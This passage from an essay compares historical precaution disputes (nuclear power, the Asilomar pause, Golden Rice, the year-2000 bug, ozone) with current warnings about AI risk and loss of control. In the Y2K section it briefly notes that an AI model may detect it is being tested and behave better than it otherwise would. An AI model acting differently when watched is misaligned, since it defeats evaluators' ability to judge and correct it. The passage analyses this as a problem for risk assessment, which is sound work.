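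Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 76,000 deaths a year between 2000 and 2009. With about 440 reactors in the world, each prevented about 170 deaths a year on average. For a rough comparison, the table multiplies the 45,000 deaths in the AEC's unpublished worst case by different chances of such an accident.

| Assumed chance of the worst case, per reactor-year | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths per reactor-year |
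|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Upper limit from the data of 1965 | 90 |
| 1 in 17,000 | Rasmussen's estimate for any core melt | 2.6 |
| 1 in a million | The AEC's informal safety goal | 0.045 |

Even at 1 in 500, the reactor would kill fewer people than the coal. But whether the reactor is the safer choice also depends on the alternative. If the alternative were gas, and gas caused a tenth as many deaths as coal, the reactor would prevent only about 17 deaths a year. It would then be safer than gas at 1 in 17,000 but more dangerous at 1 in 500.

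The calculation leaves out injuries and abandoned land. It also treats 45,000 deaths in one accident as no worse than 45,000 separate deaths. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, believed that the public minded large accidents more, so in 1967 he proposed a safety limit that was stricter for large accidents.

In the 1960s both industries discouraged this kind of comparison. Walker describes an informal agreement in 1965 under which the AEC would stop criticising coal plants for air pollution and the coal lobby would stop attacking reactors on safety. The public needed to hear about both dangers to choose between coal and nuclear power.

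In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr openly compared the risks of different technologies, using accident records and each technology's benefits to ask "How safe is safe enough?" By his figures, nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. An AEC commissioner later had a similar comparison added to Rasmussen's study, partly for publicity. Reviewers criticised the comparison for setting well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside very uncertain ones. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government also assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity.

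This reasoning counts against some of the people who warned about reactors. In the 1970s several leading environmentalists preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. Even if they were right about every danger of reactors, their advice could still have killed people.

But the same reasoning strengthens the warnings about coal smoke. It also supports the advice on operator training, which could make existing reactors safer, and the warnings about ageing reactors. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies kept old reactors running because they had built few new ones. Newer designs are much less likely to suffer a meltdown, so the fear of nuclear accidents may in this respect have made accidents more likely.

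### How far the comparison with AI goes

The investor Marc Andreessen draws the comparison in his 2023 manifesto. He blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power and calls that perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The delay did harm people, but he leaves out the cost overruns, weak demand and accidents.

The accidents are the part of this history most relevant to AI. Developers who fear that warnings will slow them down have a strong reason to heed technical warnings, since a serious accident could slow them down far more. They also have a reason to publish alarming findings themselves. Anthropic may have had good reasons for redacting METR's evidence, but the AEC also thought it had good reasons for withholding its own findings in 1965.

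The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weaker on the harm caused by delay. Analysts know roughly how many people coal kills, so they can estimate the deaths that result when a country burns coal instead of building a reactor. They could make a similar estimate for a driverless car or a program that reads medical scans. For a general-purpose AI model, the alternative is often last year's model, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people die because they had to wait for the next one.

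The worst cases also differ. Even in the disaster described by the AEC's unpublished figures, the rest of the country would survive and could learn from it, as engineers learned from Three Mile Island, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to learn. Engineers could also estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI researchers have no comparable records for calculating the chance of losing control of a model. Critics can fairly call the higher estimates of extinction unreliable for this reason, which also applies to the reassuring ones.

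The nuclear delay was also much longer than the one proposed for AI. American regulators licensed no new nuclear plants for about 30 years after Three Mile Island, while Amodei asked in September 2026 for an extra year or two. A short pause can still cause deaths, and it may turn into a long one, but the deaths from three decades of burning coal are a poor measure of the harm a short pause would do.

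## Genetic engineering: the Asilomar pause and the delay of Golden Rice

Fear slowed nuclear power for decades, but a precaution need not last that long. In July 1974, biologists who had learned to combine genes from different species asked one another to halt some of their experiments, and seven months later they agreed to resume most of them. Other researchers later used the same technology to create Golden Rice, a crop meant to prevent blindness and death in poor children. They had a prototype in 1999, but in December 2025 a Philippine court order still blocked the crop's commercial release.

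### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s they usually put it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. But some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist working with a virus that carries tumour genes, was the first to pause his work. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that those genes might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory staff. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic.

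In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published the following July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

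They asked for a halt only until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the halt.

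### Matching the precautions to the danger

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

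| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into bacteria | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, weakened bacteria |
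| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to another useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, incinerated or filtered air |

Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and cloning the genes for toxins.

The most useful idea was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a spill would do little harm even if the researcher had misjudged the danger of the DNA inside them. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", which would let them reduce the risk without giving up the research.

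The scientists at Asilomar did not claim to know the risks well. They called their ratings "interim assignments", to be revised "upward or downward" with experience, and thought protection should be strictest at the start. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) names James Watson and his fellow Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg as dissenters at the final session, who warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory.

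### The guidelines of 1976 and their relaxation

NIH issued guidelines in July 1976 that set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the top level, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

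NIH could enforce these rules because it paid for most of the research. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without authorisation. NIH's penalties affected his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

Relaxing the rules took longer than the scientists had hoped. The guidelines allowed for amendments, according to the National Library of Medicine. But the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, thinks their main fault was that they had no clear procedure for amendments, so a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them. He makes this criticism in his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time.

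In December 1978 NIH issued revised guidelines that, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, suggested moving the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Within weeks Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, worried that NIH was still relaxing the rules too slowly. By about 1982 NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions, and some of the organisers had supported abolishing the advisory committee they had helped create.

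People who raise an alarm don't usually press for its end, but these scientists had an incentive to do so that campaigners often lack, because the precautions restricted their own work.

### Was the pause worth it?

Watson later regretted the halt he had requested. Distillations magazine quotes him calling it "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of, and in 1978 he published an article titled *Trying to bury Asilomar*. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, a quotations site, he wrote that he knew of no illness caused by a genetically manipulated organism. He concluded that scientists should never postpone experiments with clear benefits "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified".

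Watson was right that the alarm was largely false. Walters agrees that the research "turned out not to pose unique dangers", but argues that nobody had a firm basis for saying so in 1973 or 1975. Quantifying a danger takes time, and Watson's rule would let the work continue in the meantime, however serious the danger might be. In 1925 nobody had measured what leaded petrol would do to the public, so the rule would have favoured the companies selling it.

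Fredrickson argues, more subtly, that the containment rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", since researchers could not easily do the experiments that would have revealed them. The same problem came up at the leaded petrol conference, where an official objected that a committee would have nobody to study if sales stopped. The 1974 letter had partly provided for this by calling for tests of the hazards along with the halt.

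The best available estimate of the delay comes from Walters, who thinks Asilomar and the NIH committee set the research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gives no calculation, and he served on the committee and admires it. The estimate is plausible, since the voluntary halt lasted seven months and NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years. Even a two-year delay can harm patients if the research leads to a new medicine, and Walters doesn't estimate how many may have waited for one.

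The defenders' other claim, that the pause won the public's trust, is harder to assess. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with doing much to calm public fears, and none of the proposed laws to control the research passed. But the letter also helped draw attention to the danger. Activists called for bans, and by 1977 Berg hardly had time for research. Fredrickson estimated that the issue took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. Without the letter, people might have been less frightened, or they might have been angrier when they learned what biologists had kept to themselves, as happened with the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study.

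### What Golden Rice was designed to do

The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has two added genes that restart beta-carotene production in the grain and turn it yellow. According to Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. More than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

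The first version of Golden Rice, ready by 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to be effective. A version with 23 times as much was ready by 2005, according to the science blog The NESS. That year Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. If that was true of the first version, a child would have needed about 130 grams a day of the second, roughly what children in rice-eating countries already eat.

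Growing Golden Rice proved harder. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), one of the crop's developers, reported mixed results from field trials in 2012 and 2013, because the grain had the intended amount of beta-carotene but the yields were disappointing (PhilRice, 2014). Vandals also attacked one of the trial sites in August 2013. The Philippines did not permit commercial growing until July 2021. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology, reports in *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* that regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States have also approved the rice.

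### The estimate of 1.4 million lost life-years

Wesseler and Zilberman, two agricultural economists, calculated what ten years without Golden Rice had cost India:

1. They took an earlier estimate that vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) a year. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.
2. They used that research's pessimistic scenario, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year.
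3. They assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002, and compared this with introducing it in 2012.
4. They discounted future benefits by 3 per cent a year, so that a year of health saved later counted for less. Starting in 2002 was then worth 5.57 million DALYs and starting in 2012 was worth 4.14 million, a loss of about 1.4 million. Without discounting, the loss was about 2 million.

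They also asked how much damage the Indian government would have to fear before it made sense to wait. They treated the decision as an option. By waiting, a government gives up some benefits but may learn whether its fears are justified. In their model, waiting makes sense only if the feared cost is at least

net benefit × (*r* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*r* + *h*)

The discount rate, *r*, is about 3 per cent, and *q* is the chance that the fears will prove unfounded, which they set at 50 per cent. The rate at which an answer arrives, *h*, is 10 per cent a year, so the average wait is ten years. These values give a fraction of 0.61. Multiplying it by the net benefit of $2.76 billion shows that the government must have feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice.

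The same formula suggests why objections are most effective just before a decision. With a ten-year wait for an answer, each dollar of feared damage outweighs up to $1.63 of net benefit. With a two-year wait, it outweighs up to $1.89, because the government gives up less by waiting. Opponents can therefore prolong a delay through a series of short waits, by raising a new doubt whenever approval is close.

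Wesseler and Zilberman call the $1.7 billion a measure of the opposition's economic power. But they inferred the government's fears from the delay, without any direct observation, so anything else that delayed the rice would also count as opposition in their estimate.

### Whether the rice was ready

The starting date of 2002 is the weakest part of the estimate. The version available then had too little beta-carotene. WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reports that Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study rice farming, found in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice. The Ecologist's *GMO golden rice trials fail*, an article by opponents of the crop, describes a published study in which researchers bred an earlier line of Golden Rice into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, and got stunted plants that produced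 less grain.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the crop by 2002 and that regulation had caused some of the technical problems. Regulators approve one "event" at a time, meaning one insertion of the new genes into a plant's DNA. Testing many events at once would have been faster, but regulation made it very expensive, so the developers had to pick one and breed it slowly into local varieties. The crop's history gives this reply some support, since PhilRice's first trials used an event called R, but the variety it registered in 2022 carries event E.

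Nobody has separated the delay due to biology from the delay due to regulation. The undiscounted loss of 2 million DALYs falls by 204,000 for every year that the breeders would have needed anyway. If they could have had a good variety by 2007, about 1 million would remain for the decade. Stone adds, in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), that even approved rice would need a company to grow the seed and a way of reaching poor children.

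Opponents also point to other remedies for vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that the Philippines had reduced the deficiency by other means, but they chose to study India because they expected the problem to last longer there.

Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* exaggerates in describing the crop as ready "except for the regulatory approval process". But even a tenth of the 1.4 million would be a heavy loss, borne by children who had no say. Reviews cited by Wesseler and Zilberman found no support for the claim that genetically modified crops harm human health.

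### The Philippine court order

In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others asked the Philippine Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine. In April 2023 the court issued a writ of kalikasan, an order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. A year later the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops, the Inquirer reported. Developers had to stop work until they had dealt with all safety, health and legal issues, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

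Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase, but only to say that governments should not use uncertainty as a reason to delay precautions. Demanding certainty before allowing a crop is closer to Joseph Aub's impossible rule that somebody first prove leaded petrol harmless.

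PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025.

### Why one precaution was easier to end

The 1974 pause and the Philippine restriction on Golden Rice were each meant to last until a condition was met. The scientists who called for the pause wanted the hazards either better evaluated or adequately contained, and they asked NIH to work on both. The developers of Golden Rice have to resolve all the issues, so opponents can always prolong the restriction by raising another.

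The biologists also had a committee that could revise the rules and move one type of experiment to a lower level of containment without changing the rules for the others. A court mainly decides the case in front of it, and a developer with new evidence may have to wait years for an appeal.

Tests could also answer most of the questions asked at Asilomar, such as whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory or makes an animal ill. But part of the dispute over Golden Rice is political. When regulators approved a different modified rice in April 2026, with added iron and zinc, the MASIPAG network wanted its release suspended. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that the network feared harm to people's health and to crop diversity. It also feared that companies would own the seed and farmers would fall into debt,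 and it wanted the government to treat malnutrition as a result of poverty. The concerns about ownership, debt and poverty are reasonable, but a feeding trial can't settle them. Public institutes developed the new rice, and Filipino farmers already grow genetically modified maize on 741,000 hectares.

This comparison supports a common reply to the claim that precautions stifle technology, that precautions should be temporary and open to revision. Whoever imposes one should say what evidence would end it, who will gather that evidence, and who can change the rules in response. Watson's objection is much stronger against a ban with no provision for ending it than against a seven-month halt.

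A temporary permission needs the same conditions, as the neglected follow-up to the 1926 decision on leaded petrol showed.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want more caution with AI have openly borrowed from Asilomar. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2023 pause letter, held a conference there that produced a set of principles for AI, according to the French campaigning site Inf'OGM. Opponents of a pause can cite Watson, since the worst dangers of AI are also hard to quantify, while many of its benefits are easier to quantify. Amodei's objection that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much fits the comparison better, because if he is right, the pause would have had an end date but few useful tests.

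AI developers would also be harder to restrain than the genetic engineers of the 1970s. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only a "very tiny number of people" did recombinant DNA work then, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. NIH could threaten to withhold grants from those researchers, but no single funder has that power over AI companies. Biology has also become less dependent on government grants. By 1995 American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research, compared with $13.4 billion from the federal government.

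About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary and discussed the use of AI in biotechnology, among other subjects. They published 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a single verdict, and each entreaty needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, a campaigners' blog post, reports general agreement on red lines around biological weapons and "mirror life" (bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules).

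Other campaigners rejected the meeting's authority. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports their view that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves. Karpf makes the same objection to letting AI companies set their own pace. The scientists of 1975 partly answered this objection. They drew up the first rules themselves at an invitation-only meeting, but then handed them to a public agency. Its committee met in public, published its records and, from late 1978, included many more people from outside science.

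## The year-2000 bug and the ozone layer: judging a warning after prevention

Unlike the biologists who paused their work in 1974, the engineers who repaired the year-2000 computer bug (Y2K) could not later test whether the danger had been real, because they could not go through 1 January 2000 again without the repairs. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the money prevented a disaster. The damage to the ozone layer raises the same question, but in that case scientists have modelled what would have happened without preventive action.

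### The two-digit fault

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an error this caused in 1992, when Mary Bandar, aged 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because the computer had her year of birth as 88 and subtracted it from 92.

In 2000 the same subtraction would go wrong for almost everyone. For a person born in 1960, it would be 00 minus 60, giving an age of minus 60. Comparing dates would also fail, because 00 is less than 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its computer treated 99 as later than 00.

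Programmers could fix a date by expanding the year to four digits or by "windowing", in which the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Either way, someone first had to find every date, and one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors to check on its offshore platforms.

Nobody knew how bad the failures would be. Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that it might be a "bump in the road" or cause "a major worldwide recession", according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Some people expected civilisation to collapse and stored water and tinned food.

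Estimates of spending on the year-2000 bug vary widely. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives American totals ranging from the Commerce Department's $100 billion to $225 billion, the top of a range from the consultancy Gartner. For worldwide spending, it gives $320 billion, from the research firm IDC, and $500 billion, from a Newsweek journalist. Some of this money bought new computers that organisations would have needed soon anyway, so the extra cost of the bug was lower than these totals.

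### What failed

The power stayed on and aircraft kept flying. The committee listed faults from around the world, though it could not verify them all. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a botched repair.

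The most serious harm he describes took longer to notice. A computer system in nine British hospitals had worked well for a decade but started getting women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect test results, and women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. A health visitor in Yorkshire found the fault after noticing an unusual number of babies with the condition.

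### The argument that it was a false alarm

The best evidence that the year-2000 bug was a false alarm is that countries that spent little on it also suffered little. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* cites Russia, China and small African nations. The Australian economist John Quiggin makes the argument most fully in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He recounts that Italy's official body on the bug did not meet until February 1999, and that a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year. Eastern Europe did even less, he writes, yet neither Italy nor Eastern Europe suffered serious disruption.

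Many small American firms had not prepared either, and few reported trouble. Quiggin infers that they had successfully used "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break. He thinks large organisations should have done the same for all but a few critical systems.

Quiggin also argues that people could have known this before 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur that year, which left 65 per cent for later. He had seen no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so his best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero.

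That estimate is too confident because, as with reactors in 1965, a record without failures rules out only high failure rates. If three critical failures are expected in a year, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Seeing none in 1999 was therefore compatible with five or six in 2000. Repairs also partly explain why there were none, since organisations had reason to start with the systems that would fail first. But five or six failures would not have ended civilisation, so the argument counts against the most extreme forecasts.

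Quiggin uses managers' incentives to explain why so many careful organisations would have spent so much even if the danger was small. Managers who recommended waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, for any failure, but would get little credit for the savings. Recommending repairs was safe, because if nothing happened, managers could say the repairs had worked. These incentives would have encouraged overspending even if every manager sincerely believed in the danger.

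### The replies

Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that they found real faults. When a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

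Thomas chose these examples because they are striking, so they don't show how common such faults were. His figures from the food company Kraft are more useful because they include the equipment that worked. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or about three, had a fault. That is fewer than one in 250 of the controllers tested, but Kraft considered all the faulty ones critical because a fault could leave food undercooked. It could not have found them without checking the rest.

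The engineers answer the argument about Italy by saying that the country benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Multinational companies fixed their equipment wherever they operated, and suppliers sold corrected software to everyone. Programmers also developed tools that found faulty dates automatically. In 1996 a repair cost one or two dollars per line of code, and people expected the price to rise above four dollars, but it fell to a few cents. Countries that started late could therefore do the work quickly and cheaply. Some turned their clocks back, which put off the problem.

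Quiggin objects that if Italy could rely on American work, Australia could have too. This is a good argument against Australia's spending, which officials put at 12 billion Australian dollars. But it doesn't show the danger was unreal, because somebody had to do the work first.

Italy also spent money on the problem. Thomas quotes international figures that put its spending at $97 per telephone line, a rough measure of how much technology a country uses, against $195 in the United States. These figures may understate the gap, because they seem to cover only 1999, when the Americans had already done much of their work. IDC's American total of $134 billion is about $780 per line. If Italy had spent little before 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line for a similar result.

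There may also have been more trouble abroad than was reported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Bennett thought that many people overseas were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Organisations could have kept a billing error quiet, but a national power cut would have been very hard to hide.

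### Was the spending proportionate?

The official reviews support the people who did the repairs. The Senate committee concluded that "the level of effort was justified", given what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999. It is fair to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. But the committee had spent two years urging organisations to act, so it was partly judging its own work, and it did not compare the costs with the benefits. Australia's 17-page official review did not compare them either.

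In *Y2K*, a later essay, Quiggin complains that almost no peer-reviewed work has assessed the problem or the alternatives. His own paper makes the main academic case that most of the money was wasted, and he had argued in print before 2000 that the fears were exaggerated. Thomas had led international work on the bug at the consultants Deloitte. Both therefore had a reason to want their side proved right, although Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat and Quiggin accepts that some critical systems needed repair.

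Together they suggest that the spending was justified for systems such as reactors, hospital laboratories and bank payments, where a fault could do serious harm before anyone noticed. It was excessive for equipment that was easy to repair or did not depend on the date, such as the microwave ovens that Quiggin recalls officials wanted his organisation to check.

Forecasts about embedded chips, the small processors inside other machines, did much to cause the excess. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests a year later put the figure at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Testing a good sample of chips earlier would have cost money but might have saved much more. Earlier action on ordinary software would also have helped. In a 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70 per cent of computer managers but only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware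 of the bug.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

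Manufacturers dismissed the warning as an untested theory, and the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, reportedly called it science fiction. In 1975 DuPont advertised that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol, but this time independent scientists did the research. In 1985 British researchers reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and later agreed to end it almost completely. In 1988 DuPont, which by then also hoped to sell the substitutes, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

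Industry had warned that replacing CFCs would be very expensive. It turned out to be easier than expected, partly because electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Between 1988 and 1993, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its estimate of the cost per kilogram by almost a third, even though the target had risen from halving CFCs to eliminating them. Both figures are estimates, not actual costs, but they suggest the early cost forecasts were too high.

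In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without any regulation of CFCs and similar chemicals to find out what the agreement had prevented. They assumed that production would grow by 3 per cent a year, reaching about ten times its 1987 level by 2065.

| Year in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17 per cent of its ozone since 1980 |
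| 2053 to 2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics falls to almost nothing, after decades without change |
| 2060 | Ultraviolet light strong enough to burn skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67 per cent of its ozone since 1980 |

The tropical result shows the danger of waiting for visible damage. Ozone measurements there would have looked normal until 2053, and then nearly all of the ozone would have disappeared within about five years.

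The simulation's weakest assumption is that nobody would have acted for so long. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and other governments would probably have responded as skin cancers increased. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how dangerous CFCs were than of how much the Montreal Protocol achieved by itself. A late response would still have allowed lasting harm, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

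### The prevention paradox

Both warnings led people to act, and in both cases the worst did not happen, so the prevention paradox can make both look mistaken. (Epidemiologists also use the term for something else, a measure that helps a population a lot but each person in it very little.)

When people take precautions and no disaster follows, they learn little about whether the warning was true. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent without precautions and 5 per cent with them. If it is false, there will be no disaster either way. When people take no precautions and nothing happens, the chance that the warning was true falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. When they do take precautions and nothing happens, it falls only to about 49 per cent. People who laughed at the year-2000 bug on 2 January reasoned as if no one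 had taken precautions.

To do better, analysts need evidence of what would have happened without the precautions. There are three main kinds.

**Untreated comparison groups** are people, companies or countries that faced the same danger and did not act. Italy is a poor example because it did some work and benefited from other countries' repairs. Thomas gives a much clearer example from a related fault. On 31 December 1996, software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the plant shut down, damaging its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and overrode the system by hand. The damage at the first plant shows what the second avoided because of the warning. Ozone had no such comparison group because all countries share one atmosphere.

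**Near misses** are failures that could have been much worse, or that people caught in a test. The Swedish reactor's shutdown is one example. The Antarctic ozone hole was similar because it exposed the damage while most of the layer was still intact. A near miss can show that a hazard exists, but analysts also need to know how many systems passed testing.

Analysts can calculate what would have happened without prevention if they use a model that has already matched measurements. Scientists had checked the link between CFCs and ozone loss in laboratories and in the atmosphere before Newman and colleagues ran their simulation. The early forecasts about embedded chips had no comparable support, and testing showed they were wrong.

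### Comparing AI with the year-2000 bug

Commentators in 2026, including Smith (2026) in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, have likened the warnings about AI to those about the year-2000 bug. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, a blog post by Bryan (2026), rejects the comparison because the bug had a deadline and a known repair, while AI risk has neither. These differences are real, but they don't settle whether the AI warnings are false alarms.

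Comparing developers would help analysts judge the warnings, which will look better founded if developers who take few precautions have more accidents than careful ones. If they don't, even after analysts allow for safety methods they have copied, the warnings will look more like the exaggerated forecasts for 2000. Near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, also count as evidence.

AI risks are harder to test for than the year-2000 bug was. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened, and a payroll program ran the same way whether or not it was being tested. Evaluators can remove an AI model's safeguards in a sealed environment, but the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

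Human extinction, like the loss of the ozone layer, would leave no untreated group for comparison, so analysts would have to rely on a tested model. Atmospheric scientists could check their model against decades of measurements, but no model of how people might lose control of AI has yet passed a similar test.

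## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight disputes, including who stood to gain if people believed the warning and who stood to gain if they dismissed it. These interests did not necessarily influence anyone.

| Dispute and warning | Objection | Who could gain from belief | Who could gain from dismissal | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
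| Extinction statement, 2023: AI could wipe out humanity | It distracts from present harms and advertises AI | AI companies, safety campaigners | Companies facing new rules, campaigners on other harms | Politicians repeated the warning; work on present harms went on | Nobody knows yet |
| California's bills, 2024–2026: AI could help cause mass casualties | Rules would slow innovation and drive companies away | Anthropic, which already met much of SB 53 | AI developers and their investors | Newsom vetoed the strict bill and signed a mild one | SB 53 has caused no obvious slowdown; nobody could test SB 1047 |
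| September 2026: people could soon lose control of AI | It is a hoax, and slowing down would help China | Anthropic, which was in the lead | Chipmakers, politicians promising growth | Trump set up a task force; Anthropic promised evaluators more access | Nobody knows yet |
| Leaded petrol, 1925: exhaust could slowly poison the public | Facts, not fears, should decide | No obvious commercial interest | Makers of the additive | Sales resumed after a short study | Lead harmed millions |
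| NASA: crews faced a high risk of death | The numbers would do harm, and good engineering was enough | No obvious commercial interest | Managers who needed funding | Managers dropped or changed the estimates | Apollo beat its estimate; NASA lost two Shuttles |
| Nuclear power: an accident could kill thousands | Serious accidents were very unlikely | Coal industry | Reactor builders, the AEC | Construction slowed after accidents and cost overruns | Accidents were rare; coal killed far more people |
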